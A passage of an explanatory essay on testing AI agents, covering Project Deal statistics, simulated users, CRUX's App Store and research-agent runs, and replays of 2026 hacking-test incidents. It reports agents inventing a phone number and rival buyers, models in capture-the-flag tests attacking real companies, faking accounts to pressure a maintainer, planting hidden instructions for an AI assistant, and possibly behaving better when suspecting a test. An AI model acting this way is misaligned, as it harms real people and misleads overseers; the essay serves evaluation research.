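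The volunteers could choose how aggressively their agents should bargain, so bargaining style was not randomly assigned. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the asking price, the advantage fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant.

### Did people notice?

Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. But the scale ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. If those two parties were the buyer and the seller, ratings for an Opus agent that overcharged as a seller and underpaid as a buyer would still average about 4.

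The rankings are more informative. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 (61%) preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The 95% range for the Opus share is about 42% to 76%. Anthropic would have needed about 170 such people for an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 61%. So the survey can't show whether people noticed no difference or moderately preferred the better agent.

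A participant could also reasonably not care much about the price advantage. Each person took part in about five deals in Run A, as buyer or seller. At roughly $2.50 per deal, the advantage comes to less than $15 per person, which may matter less than whether the agent found a bike they wanted.

### What counts as one observation

The 782 deals are not 782 independent tests. A person with attractive belongings may get good prices for all of them, and a buyer who spends $80 on a snowboard can't also spend $65 on a bike. If people make m deals each, and two deals by the same person have correlation ρ, then n deals carry about as much information as

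n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 69 sellers, m is about 11. If ρ were 0.2, the 782 deals would be worth about 255.

Anthropic allowed for this in most of its estimates by clustering standard errors by person or seller, which treats all of one person's deals as related. The $3.64 estimate instead treats the 44 items as independent, although someone who sold five of them had the same model for all five. Its true range is therefore probably wider than the table shows.

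Clustering by person doesn't account for competition between people. Suppose two sellers each offer a bike and only one buyer wants one. If the seller with Opus gets the sale, Opus appears to be worth one extra deal. But if both sellers had Opus, there would still be only one sale. The two extra deals per person in the table therefore measure an advantage over participants with Haiku, and giving everyone Opus might add far fewer.

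To test whether one person gains from a stronger agent in a mixed market, the unit of analysis should be that person's total result in one run, compared with their result in another. Anthropic's estimate of 2.07 extra deals uses this comparison. It depends on the people who switched models between Runs B and C, probably about half of the 69, because only they have results under both models.

Measuring how weaker agents for half the people affect a market requires comparing whole runs, because all the agents in a run affect each other. There were only two all-Opus runs and two mixed runs, so the difference between their averages has to be more than 4.3 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant at the 5% level. If that standard deviation were 15 deals, the mixed runs would have to average about 65 fewer deals than the all-Opus runs for the difference to be significant.

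More runs would help with both questions, and they are easy to add because people don't have to swap anything afterwards. Eight mixed runs instead of two would roughly halve the uncertainty about the extra deals. But even a thousand runs would involve the same 69 volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues they would see again the next day. One of them told Claude that it was important to come across as nice and not as a haggler. A market of strangers, some of them dishonest, could give a different result, and a tester would need to recruit other groups to find out.

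### When people can't change their minds

Fixing people's wishes in advance makes the runs comparable, but it leaves out how people would react to the market as it unfolds. One volunteer's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the volunteer already owned. A person watching the market would probably have stopped that purchase. They might also have raised a price when several buyers showed interest, or decided not to sell something after all.

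*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much consulting a user matters in 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In half of them, both agents had only a written description of what their users wanted, much as in Project Deal. In the other half, one agent could consult its user throughout and needed the user's consent to close a deal. That side's payout was 13.7% higher on average. Consulting the user only at the start gave about half of this gain, and there was no gain when the user merely told the agent to decide.

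Agents that could consult a user also misbehaved towards the other side about twice as often as those that could not, for example by inventing rival buyers. Much of this misbehaviour would not appear in a market without users present.

Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, gained 19.0% from consulting its user, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. If Opus 4.5 also gains little, Haiku's disadvantage could shrink when people stay involved. But the experiment that measured these gains did not include Opus 4.5, and its users were language models.

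### Simulating the people instead

A tester can repeat a trial as often as they like if a language model takes the place of the people. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had models bargain over real consumer products as both buyers and sellers. Anthropic notes that the paper's conclusions about stronger models were similar to those of Project Deal. But a simulated person may not behave like a real one, and several teams have measured the difference.

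*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated customers on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as returning a product or changing a flight. The customers were played by 451 paid people and then by 31 simulated users, and the agent was GPT-5.2 in both cases. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. The margin of error for the human figure is about 4 points, so chance doesn't explain the 14-point gap. Most of the general-purpose models used to simulate customers made the agent look better than it was with people.

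The simulated customers were easier to help than real people. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed only a name and a postcode, got an error, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, polite sentences and needed three. 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's messages.

Four models trained specifically to imitate people erred in the other direction, with success rates below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues think these models were bad at following the role-play instructions. In a trial with 50 tasks, asking an ordinary model to be vaguer and more impatient made the simulated success rates match the human ones less well.

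In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with a simulated user overestimated an agent's success with people on some tasks and underestimated it on others. They chose 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user, taking three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%. People in the United States then tried the tasks with the same agent. It succeeded with people 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation.

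Task selection may explain part of the second result. An agent that solves a task 30.8% of the time will still fail it five times in a row in about 16% of cases, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably never that hard. The overestimate at 60% is harder to explain this way, though it is based on only three tasks.

Across all six levels, the errors largely cancelled out. The agent averaged 45.2% with people and, because of how the tasks were selected, 50% with the simulated user. Comparing only the averages would have made the simulation look fairly accurate, although it was off by about 15 points at a typical level. The agent's score also depended on which model played the customer, rising from 67.0% to 75.9% on the full set of 115 shopping tasks when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7.

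In both studies, people were acting out goals that someone had given them. For a market like Project Deal, it matters more whether simulated people decide to buy when real ones would. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined this using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a model part of a real conversation, asked it to write the customer's next message, and compared the result with the customer's actual message.

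The model imitated eventual buyers well, but it showed too little resistance when imitating people who never bought (13.5% of simulated messages, compared with 25.1% of real ones). Real customers said they were busy and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price. Telling the model that it could lose interest mainly made it underestimate the buyers. A simulated Project Deal might therefore have too many interested buyers and too few people who would rather not buy.

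None of these three studies tested two agents with both people and simulated users, so they don't show whether testing with simulated users would rank the agents wrongly. An error that raised every agent's score equally would cancel out, as shared drift does. But an agent that is good at drawing out missing details loses its advantage when a simulated customer volunteers everything. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. In a market like Project Deal, a tester could run the agents once with real interviews and once with interviews made up by a model, and check whether Opus beats Haiku by the same amount.

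## CRUX: one attempt to publish an app

Anthropic could run Project Deal's market four times in a week because nobody had to swap anything until the end. Publishing an app in Apple's App Store is harder to repeat, because each attempt takes up Apple's reviewers' time and any success adds an app to the store. CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a research project led from Princeton University, had an agent try it once. The agent built a simple breathing-exercise app, and Apple approved it ten days later.

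Kapoor and colleagues, who run CRUX, argue that single runs like this should be used alongside benchmarks because they can give early warning of what agents will soon do widely.

### The argument for a few long tests

Kapoor and colleagues think benchmark scores can be too high or too low. A score can be too high because a task precise enough for automatic grading is also precise enough for a developer to train on. The model may then get better at tasks like those in the test without getting better at the work the test is meant to measure. A score can also be too low because an agent that could do the work may fail on an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA or a rate limit, and nobody can step in to help it across hundreds of tasks. Hundreds of very large tasks would also be too expensive for any benchmark. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on one such task, having Claude agents write a C compiler,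 a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

They propose running a few long tasks with a generous budget, and they use five features to place a test on the scale between a benchmark and an open-world evaluation:

- **Openness:** whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms.
- **Complexity and duration:** whether the task would take a person days or weeks.
- **Number of tasks:** whether there are few enough to inspect each one closely.
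- **Human intervention:** whether people may help the agent past incidental obstacles.
- **Method of evaluation:** whether the result rests mainly on reading the logs or on an average score.

No single feature determines whether an evaluation is open-world. The C compiler experiment counts as one even though the agents worked in a sandbox. ClawBench uses live websites, but its 153 half-hour tasks and its pass rates make it closer to an ordinary benchmark.

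Kapoor and colleagues also list the limitations of such tests. Two groups running nominally the same test may get results that can't be compared. With so few runs, the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents, so the tests can't reliably rank models. Grading takes a lot of experts' time, and even experts may miss things in logs that can reach hundreds of millions of tokens. Human help makes it harder to tell how much of the work the agent did. The internet also changes, so an agent tested a year later has more information to draw on. Kapoor and colleagues accept the loss of standardisation because they think standardisation is part of what makes benchmarks unlike real work.

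### Building and submitting the app

CRUX used a simple app so that the task would test the agent's handling of paperwork more than its programming. The agent had to sign the app with digital certificates, publish a privacy policy on a web page, prepare screenshots, fill in Apple's compliance forms and answer any objections from the reviewers. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with the OpenClaw scaffold, and had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail.

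The team told the agent that this was a test and that it would be judged on how often it needed avoidable help. They reasoned that models increasingly recognise tests anyway, and that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it knew it was being tested. They also worried that without clear rules the agent would avoid asking for help even when it should.

Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. The team then did two dry runs, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's review queue. The dry runs exposed faults in the scaffold, which the team fixed. They also showed that the agent could handle a permission pop-up by taking a screenshot and simulating a click on "Allow". But the agent didn't submit an app until the run that counted, so the dry runs couldn't reveal any problems with submission or review, the part of the task that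 most interested the team.

In the real attempt, the agent needed 45 minutes to build the app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection. The published app works except for a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors.

Another problem was that the agent entered a phone number on Apple's form that came from a range reserved for fiction. It could have asked the team for a number, as it did when it couldn't find its login details. The team was checking on the agent once a day and noticed the number only when it later reviewed the logs, and it could not have found the problem from the run's outcome alone.

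The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app, and the rest went on checking for news from Apple while the agent waited. Kapoor and colleagues had set the agent to check every 5 minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30, which makes up to 2,880 checks over ten days, at roughly 34 cents each. At the same price per check, the usual interval would have cut the cost of waiting to about $160.

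Partway through the wait, the agent began delegating the checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes without being told to, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days would have cost $8,400. The $1,000 total therefore depends heavily on the checking interval and the length of Apple's queue that month, and a tester who repeated the run with an equally capable agent could get a very different bill.

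### Five interventions or one

People stepped in five times during the run. The table shows how Kapoor and colleagues classified the causes. They described the causes without numbering the interventions, so the first two rows may overlap.

| What a person had to do | Class |
|---|---|
| Approve sensitive dialogs, such as two-factor login prompts, where Apple blocks simulated clicks | Apple's requirement |
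| Log in to the Apple developer account | Apple's requirement |
| Approve the app's release | Apple's requirement |
| Restart OpenClaw after its background process crashed | Infrastructure |
| Respond when the agent couldn't find login details it already had | The agent's own failure |

The May 2026 paper by Kapoor and colleagues reports one avoidable intervention. Their April essay on the same run reports two errors, one of which required an intervention, because it also counts the phone number. Counting every human step in the run would give five.

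The right number of interventions to count depends on the question. Apple wants to know whether to expect a flood of apps made by agents. Its own requirements hardly matter for that question, because a spammer can easily approve a few dialogs by hand. A small business that wants to leave an agent alone for ten days would also count the crash, for a total of two avoidable interventions, because it gets the model and the scaffold together. *Emergence WebVoyager* would also have counted the crash as a failure, because its rules include bugs in the agent's own software. Kapoor and colleagues call their decision on the crash a judgment call.

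The lost login details were a small failure. A team member suggested reusing the details the agent already had and completing the two-factor check. The agent instead found an access key in a hidden folder and went back to monitoring the review. Kapoor and colleagues see this as a lapse of memory, since the agent could clearly do the task once prompted. For a user who isn't there to prompt it, whether the agent forgot or was unable to do the task may not matter much.

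Counting interventions can also reward bad behavior. The agent would have acted better if it had asked the team for a phone number, but its count of avoidable interventions would have risen from one to two. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that, because the agent knew the team was counting, the rules may have encouraged it to invent the number. A tester could reduce this incentive by also counting every piece of information the agent made up.

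### What one success shows

The run shows that an agent could get a simple app into the App Store under these conditions, with this set-up and this much help. It is very weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed.

The exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. To find the lower end, one looks for the rate at which a result this good would have a probability of only 2.5%. With one attempt, the probability of a success is the success rate itself, so the limit is 2.5%. The upper end is 100% because an agent that never fails would have produced the same result. If an agent succeeds n times in n independent attempts, the lower limit is

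0.025^(1/n)

Five successes in a row would raise the limit to 48%, and ten would raise it to 69%. Reaching 90% would take 36 in a row. At $1,000 per attempt, those would cost $36,000, and Apple would have to review 36 apps made only for a test.

For an early warning, Kapoor and colleagues want to know the most an agent can do under favorable conditions, not its success rate, because what is possible today with effort may soon be common. Spammers can also try repeatedly. If the true success rate were 50%, a spammer would pay about $50 per published app, at $25 per submission and without monitoring. At 2.5%, the cost would be about $1,000, which is too much for most spam but likely to fall as models get cheaper and better. Apple loses little by preparing for a threat that turns out to be small, but waiting for 36 successes could leave it unprepared.

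A company that needs its app in the store by a certain date has to know how reliable the agent is, and a range from 2.5% to 100% is too wide to be useful. Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding measures such as pass@k or success rate per dollar where testers can afford extra runs.

One run per agent isn't enough to rank agents either. Suppose a second agent tries once and Apple rejects its app. If both agents succeed half the time on average, one will succeed and the other fail in half of such comparisons. Even if one agent succeeded every time and the other always failed, each would need four attempts for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

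### The second experiment

For CRUX's next experiment, published in August 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8, again with OpenClaw, along with $3,000 in model fees, computing power for experiments and six days to write a paper. The original papers' authors then graded the results, acting as conference reviewers. One paper got 2 out of 6 and the other got 1, both clear rejections.

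The agents handled nearly all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak tests, and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues report three interventions: they patched a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. The last two were attempts to get a better result, and would have weakened the claim that the agents had done the research alone if the papers had been accepted. The reviewers rejected the papers despite this help, which makes the negative result more convincing.

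The bug is a more serious problem for the negative result. The patch reset the agent's session 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, and the agent lost part of its working context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two papers were about equally poor. They also reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's own model and coding scaffold. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and made most of the same mistakes. The rerun changed both the model and the scaffold, but its result makes a fault in OpenClaw a less likely explanation for the negative result.

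Two failures are weak evidence about the success rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for no successes in two attempts runs from 0% to 84%, and it assumes that the two questions were a random sample of AI research, which they were not. The logs provide stronger evidence, because Kirgis and colleagues saw similar mistakes in all five runs they count: two pilots, the two main runs and the rerun with Codex. The result applies to models that already have successors, and the team plans to test newer ones.

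People's expectations can affect how they interpret logs. Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves in a runaway process. Their coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had locked themselves into an early conclusion. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave predictions, and their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan want future tests to include "adversarial collaborators" on the core team.

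### Checking an analysis and repeating a run

Critics can dismiss such tests as anecdotes, with one run, no standard procedure and no exact way to repeat it. Kapoor and colleagues accept that these are real limitations. Their answer is better reporting, for which they make six recommendations:

1. State which ability the test measures and what a success would imply.
2. Record when, why and how people intervene.
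3. Analyse the logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent during the run, for instance with a second agent that flags anything unusual.
5. Do dry runs first.
6. Report the cost alongside the result.

Almost every earlier test they surveyed lacked a clear statement of purpose, a record of interventions, public logs or an account of the cost. The first CRUX run had all of these, but its daily checks fell short of the fourth recommendation, which is to monitor runs live. They cite the invented phone number and AI Village's unsolicited emails as reasons for this recommendation.

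This answers part of the objection well. People usually have to take an anecdote on trust, but anyone can look up the phone number in the CRUX logs, argue that the crash should count against the agent, or search for problems that the team missed. But the logs still cover only one trial. Kapoor and colleagues say that publishing logs allows "replicability", meaning that others can verify the analysis. Many researchers use that word for getting the same result from a new experiment, which published logs can't provide.

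Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) provide a second analysis in *Transect*, using software that divides a long log into phases and links each label to the passage that supports it. In a CRUX research run with 13 million tokens and 79 subagent deployments, they found that the agents spent most of their effort on operational work and writing, with little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. This fits the conclusions of Kirgis and colleagues, although three of the four people behind *Transect* also worked on that study.

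The log contains 57 messages from the human operator, while Kirgis and colleagues report three interventions in their main experiment. These were different runs, and many of the messages may have been routine, but readers need to know what counts as an intervention before comparing the numbers. The run in *Transect* used Opus 4.7, which does not appear among the five runs that Kirgis and colleagues count. They also mention an early pilot with GPT-5.3 Codex that isn't among the five. Leaving out pilots is reasonable if the set-up was still changing, but a full list would let readers judge that.

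Pilditch and colleagues use language models to label the agent's behavior, and warn that rerunning those models on the same log may produce different labels. They store the original judgments so that others can inspect them. They also say that their method doesn't make up for having too few runs. Outsiders can't fully check the research experiment, because one of the original papers was still unpublished and CRUX withheld the detailed logs of that run.

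Repeating the app experiment would require a new submission, and Apple's review may have changed. CRUX told Apple's product security team about the result four weeks before publishing it, so that Apple could prepare for spam. Kapoor and colleagues don't report whether Apple changed anything. If Apple tightened its checks, the same agent might now fail. A new agent might also find the task easier if it finds the published account of the first run online. Keeping the result secret would have preserved the test conditions a little better, but defeated the purpose of an early warning.

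A tester comparing a newer agent with an older one would have to submit apps from both over the same weeks. Apple's reviewers might start rejecting the apps if they noticed many very similar ones.

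## The 2026 hacking-test incidents: from a real failure to a controlled test

The CRUX agent's most troubling act while publishing its app was inventing a phone number. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems or tried to deceive real people. Nobody could responsibly repeat those runs on the live internet to measure how often this would happen, so investigators used replays. They rebuilt the recorded situation offline, gave it to a model, and sampled what it did next many times.

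### How the tests reached real systems

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice network and retrieve a secret piece of text called the flag. Testers switch off the model's usual safeguards against hacking so they can measure its full ability.

Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in exercises built by one outside partner. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts to selected organisations, published a malicious package in a public Python software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all run by security companies that scan new packages, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter that company's database. Claude Opus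 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems and stopped when it recognised a real company. The fourth case involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately allowed internet access in its July test. Mythos 5 failed to get into the practice network and mistakenly treated a GitHub software project as part of the exercise. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and no harm resulted. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations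 in 9 of 43 runs.

Cutting the connection, as Anthropic's partner had intended, would have prevented the first group of incidents. AISI had chosen to keep the connection open and so depended more on the model's behavior and on people or software watching the runs.

### Finding a failure and measuring it

If an agent fails in a share p of its runs, the probability of seeing at least one failure in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, the tester needs

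n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs to find. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so 3,000 similar runs would take at least 30,000 hours.

Anthropic found its incidents by searching the logs of tests it had already run. It first searched about 141,000 logs and found three incidents across six runs, or one run in 23,500. In August, it discovered the fourth incident in a set of logs that the first search had left out. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million logs, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

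A search like this can discover a failure, but it is a poor way to test a fix. A tester would need about 47,000 runs each with and without the fix to have an 80% chance of detecting that it halved a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the same fix cuts the failure rate in a replay from 80% to 40%, about 20 runs of each are enough, because the replay starts at a point where the failure is likely.

The rate in a replay is conditional on that starting point. The rate in real use also depends on how often the situation comes up:

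rate in use = P(situation) × P(failure in that situation) + failures in other situations

If a situation arises once in 1,000 runs and a model fails in 80% of replays of it, the model fails that way about once in 1,250 runs. Its successor might fail in only 20% of replays but, because it is more persistent, get into the situation four times as often. The replays would then show a large improvement, even though real failures would be just as frequent.

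### How AISI replayed the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe AISI's replays:

1. They went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. When a long task fills a model's memory, the scaffold has the model write a summary and continue from that. The team used such a summary to restore the task, the model's notes and a record of what it had already done to the maintainer's project.
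2. They corrected misleading words in the summary. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", for instance, and the team changed this to "people".
3. They added up to 16 clarifications. Some said that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer's project lay outside the exercise, or that the attack would affect real people. Another said that nothing in the practice network used the maintainer's software, so the attack could not even help the model reach the flag.
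4. The model then continued the task for up to 50 turns. Claude Opus 5 made up the results of its commands, drawing on the original log where possible, so nothing reached the internet.
5. The team ran 25 samples with no clarifications, 25 with two, 25 with four and so on up to 16, for a total of 225 per model. Opus 5 classified each run, and preparing an attack counted as continuing it.
6. In separate samples, they stopped the model and asked whether the attack would harm a real person.

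Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, which puts its true rate there at 86% or more. Adding facts had not lowered the rate, although with about four the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. When the team then added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Overall, the ten models continued the attack in 42% of the replays. Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often continued even when they said, if asked, that the attack would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depends partly on the question asked. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent in the other models.

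The team varied the number of clarifications and picked them at random, so the results don't show the effect of any single one. That hardly matters for Mythos 5, which ignored all of them together, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to know which clarification had stopped another model. Another weakness is that Opus 5 invented the command results and classified the runs while also being one of the models under test.

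### Warnings before and during an attack

Anthropic and AISI published separate assessments of the AISI incident on the same day in October. Anthropic found that a warning could work well if it came early enough. The table compares both organisations' results, including those from Anthropic's September replays of the malicious Python package.

| Incident | Change to what Mythos 5 read | When | Effect |
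|---|---|---|---|
| Python package | Signs that the system was real | Before the upload | Still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays |
| Python package | Plain statement that the system was on the live internet | Before the upload | None used the original route; 22% looked for a simulated one |
| GitHub project | Warning of harm to real people | Before the attack | Share that began attacking fell from 83% to 13% |
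| GitHub project | Evidence that the developers were real | During the attack | Share that stopped rose from 2% to 5% |
| GitHub project | Up to 16 clarifications (AISI) | During the attack | No fall in the attack rate |
| GitHub project | The clarifications and an order not to attack (AISI) | During the attack | 12% still attacked |

The October figures come from Infobae. Järviniemi and colleagues began their replays after Mythos 5 had created an account and posted a message with hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI assistant. Their finding that the truth made no difference therefore agrees with Anthropic's figures for an attack already under way, and is consistent with the drop from 83% to 13%, which applies to an earlier moment.

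Anthropic calls this resistance "momentum", and its September replays show how quickly it builds up. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing the model had read. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own work followed the reminder, and to 40% when three turns did. A tester who tried the reminder only in the last position would have concluded that it nearly solved the problem.

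The replays also changed Anthropic's view of its own incidents. In July, it had called them closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each command result from the package incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

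Both organisations conclude that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task. In one of AISI's examples, the model claimed that the maintainer must be fake because the system clock gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. The two organisations differ on how serious the danger is. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's test immediately, according to *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. Järviniemi and colleagues worry that a model that argues its targets are fake can also persuade a monitor that reads its reasoning. Anthropic had found this problem in the package incident, where one of its monitors would have missed the attack, though others would have blocked it.

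### New scenarios, and models that suspect a test

A replay covers only one moment in one run, so AISI wrote 100 other simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the problem was more widespread. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, as in the original incident, and AISI counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
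|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, while OpenAI's newer models attacked more than GPT-5.5. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model reached its memory limit.

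GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the replays, which put it in the middle of an attack that Mythos 5 had prepared. In the new scenarios it had to start an attack itself, and it never got as far as delivering malicious code. Its reasoning suggests that it mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, so more capable models may score above zero.

These rates may be too high if a model attacks because it thinks the internet is simulated and expects no harm, or too low if it behaves better than usual because it thinks someone is testing its conduct. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the command results were fabricated. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real.

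Suppose Opus 5 behaved exactly like Mythos 5, except that it never attacked when it suspected a conduct test. To cut the attack rate from 60% to 1%, it would have to become suspicious in about 98% of the runs in which it would otherwise attack. Detection would have to be very reliable, so some of the improvement is probably real. But models don't write down every suspicion, so the logs can't rule out this explanation.

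In Anthropic's own simulation, modelled on the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. AISI had found 1% or less for the latter two. The gap isn't surprising, because Anthropic's exercise could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets and the two teams counted different actions. Neither figure can therefore be treated as Opus 5's general attack rate. The models in Anthropic's simulation took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

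### Cases chosen because they went wrong

Investigators replayed the GitHub attack because Mythos 5 had gone wrong there, which biases comparisons between models. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that three other models began the attack in 0 to 13% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. The gap is too large for selection alone to explain, but the other models may go wrong in situations this incident doesn't include. A fairer test would include incidents from every model in the comparison.

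A single log can also show an unusual outcome. Anthropic's internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, which looked like caution. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of samples, and it never stopped when the investigators replaced the company's name with an invented one. So the name mattered, but the good outcome in the original run was lucky.

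The measured effect of a fix also depends on where the replay starts. Anthropic tried giving the research model a command for ending the task without a penalty if the exercise was broken. When replays started from the point where the original target had gone offline, the model used the command within four turns every time. When they started later, with the model already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns in only 40% of replays. Testing only the earlier point might have suggested that the command solved the problem.

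A developer could also train a model until it passes the replay. The model might learn to respect the limits of its task, or only to recognise the incident. Later models may already have read about the package incident in training, because Anthropic has published the full log. Testing on incidents kept out of training would help to show whether a model has learned to respect limits more generally. OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of a model because of such incidents, then built tests from the failures it had observed, and that improving the model on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use. Andon Labs had similarly added problems inspired by its real shops to its simulated one.

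### Replaying ordinary conversations

A tester can avoid selecting failures by replaying ordinary use. OpenAI called an early version from 2025 "production evaluations." Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described the method in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take past conversations between users and an older model, remove identifying details, cut each one off at a certain point, and have the new model write the next reply. Counting the bad replies gives an estimate of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

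Because the conversations come from real use, common situations appear more often than rare ones. An incident replay leaves out this frequency, which is part of the formula. According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, the method might predict 15 or 6.7. The worst estimates were off by a factor of about 10.

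Part of that error is unavoidable. If the true rate is 10 bad replies in 100,000, the number in a sample of 100,000 will usually fall between 4 and 17 because of chance variation.

OpenAI's method predicted better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Compared with the much simpler method of assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one, it did better on the kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but the results across all kinds were mixed. It is still useful, because a developer mainly wants a warning when something is about to change. It can also reveal new problems, such as GPT-5.1 using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. An automated check of the replayed conversations would have caught that before release.

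A replayed conversation gives a model few clues that it is in a test, because everything before its reply really happened. Even in real use, models sometimes say they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often this happened during the company's own internal work. If the rate in a replay is close to a baseline like this, the replay is about as convincing as real use, at least judging by what the models write.

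However, the user's messages in these conversations are replies to the older model. If the new model would have asked a different question three messages earlier, the conversation might never have reached this point. Agents are harder to test this way because each action needs a result from a website or a program, and a simulated result may reveal that the situation is a test. Sampling ordinary conversations also requires an enormous number of them to include anything as rare as the attack on the GitHub project.

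### Building a test from an incident

Claude Opus 4.1's false claim in AI Village that the charity Heifer International was using its website would be a good candidate for such a test. A tester could proceed as follows:

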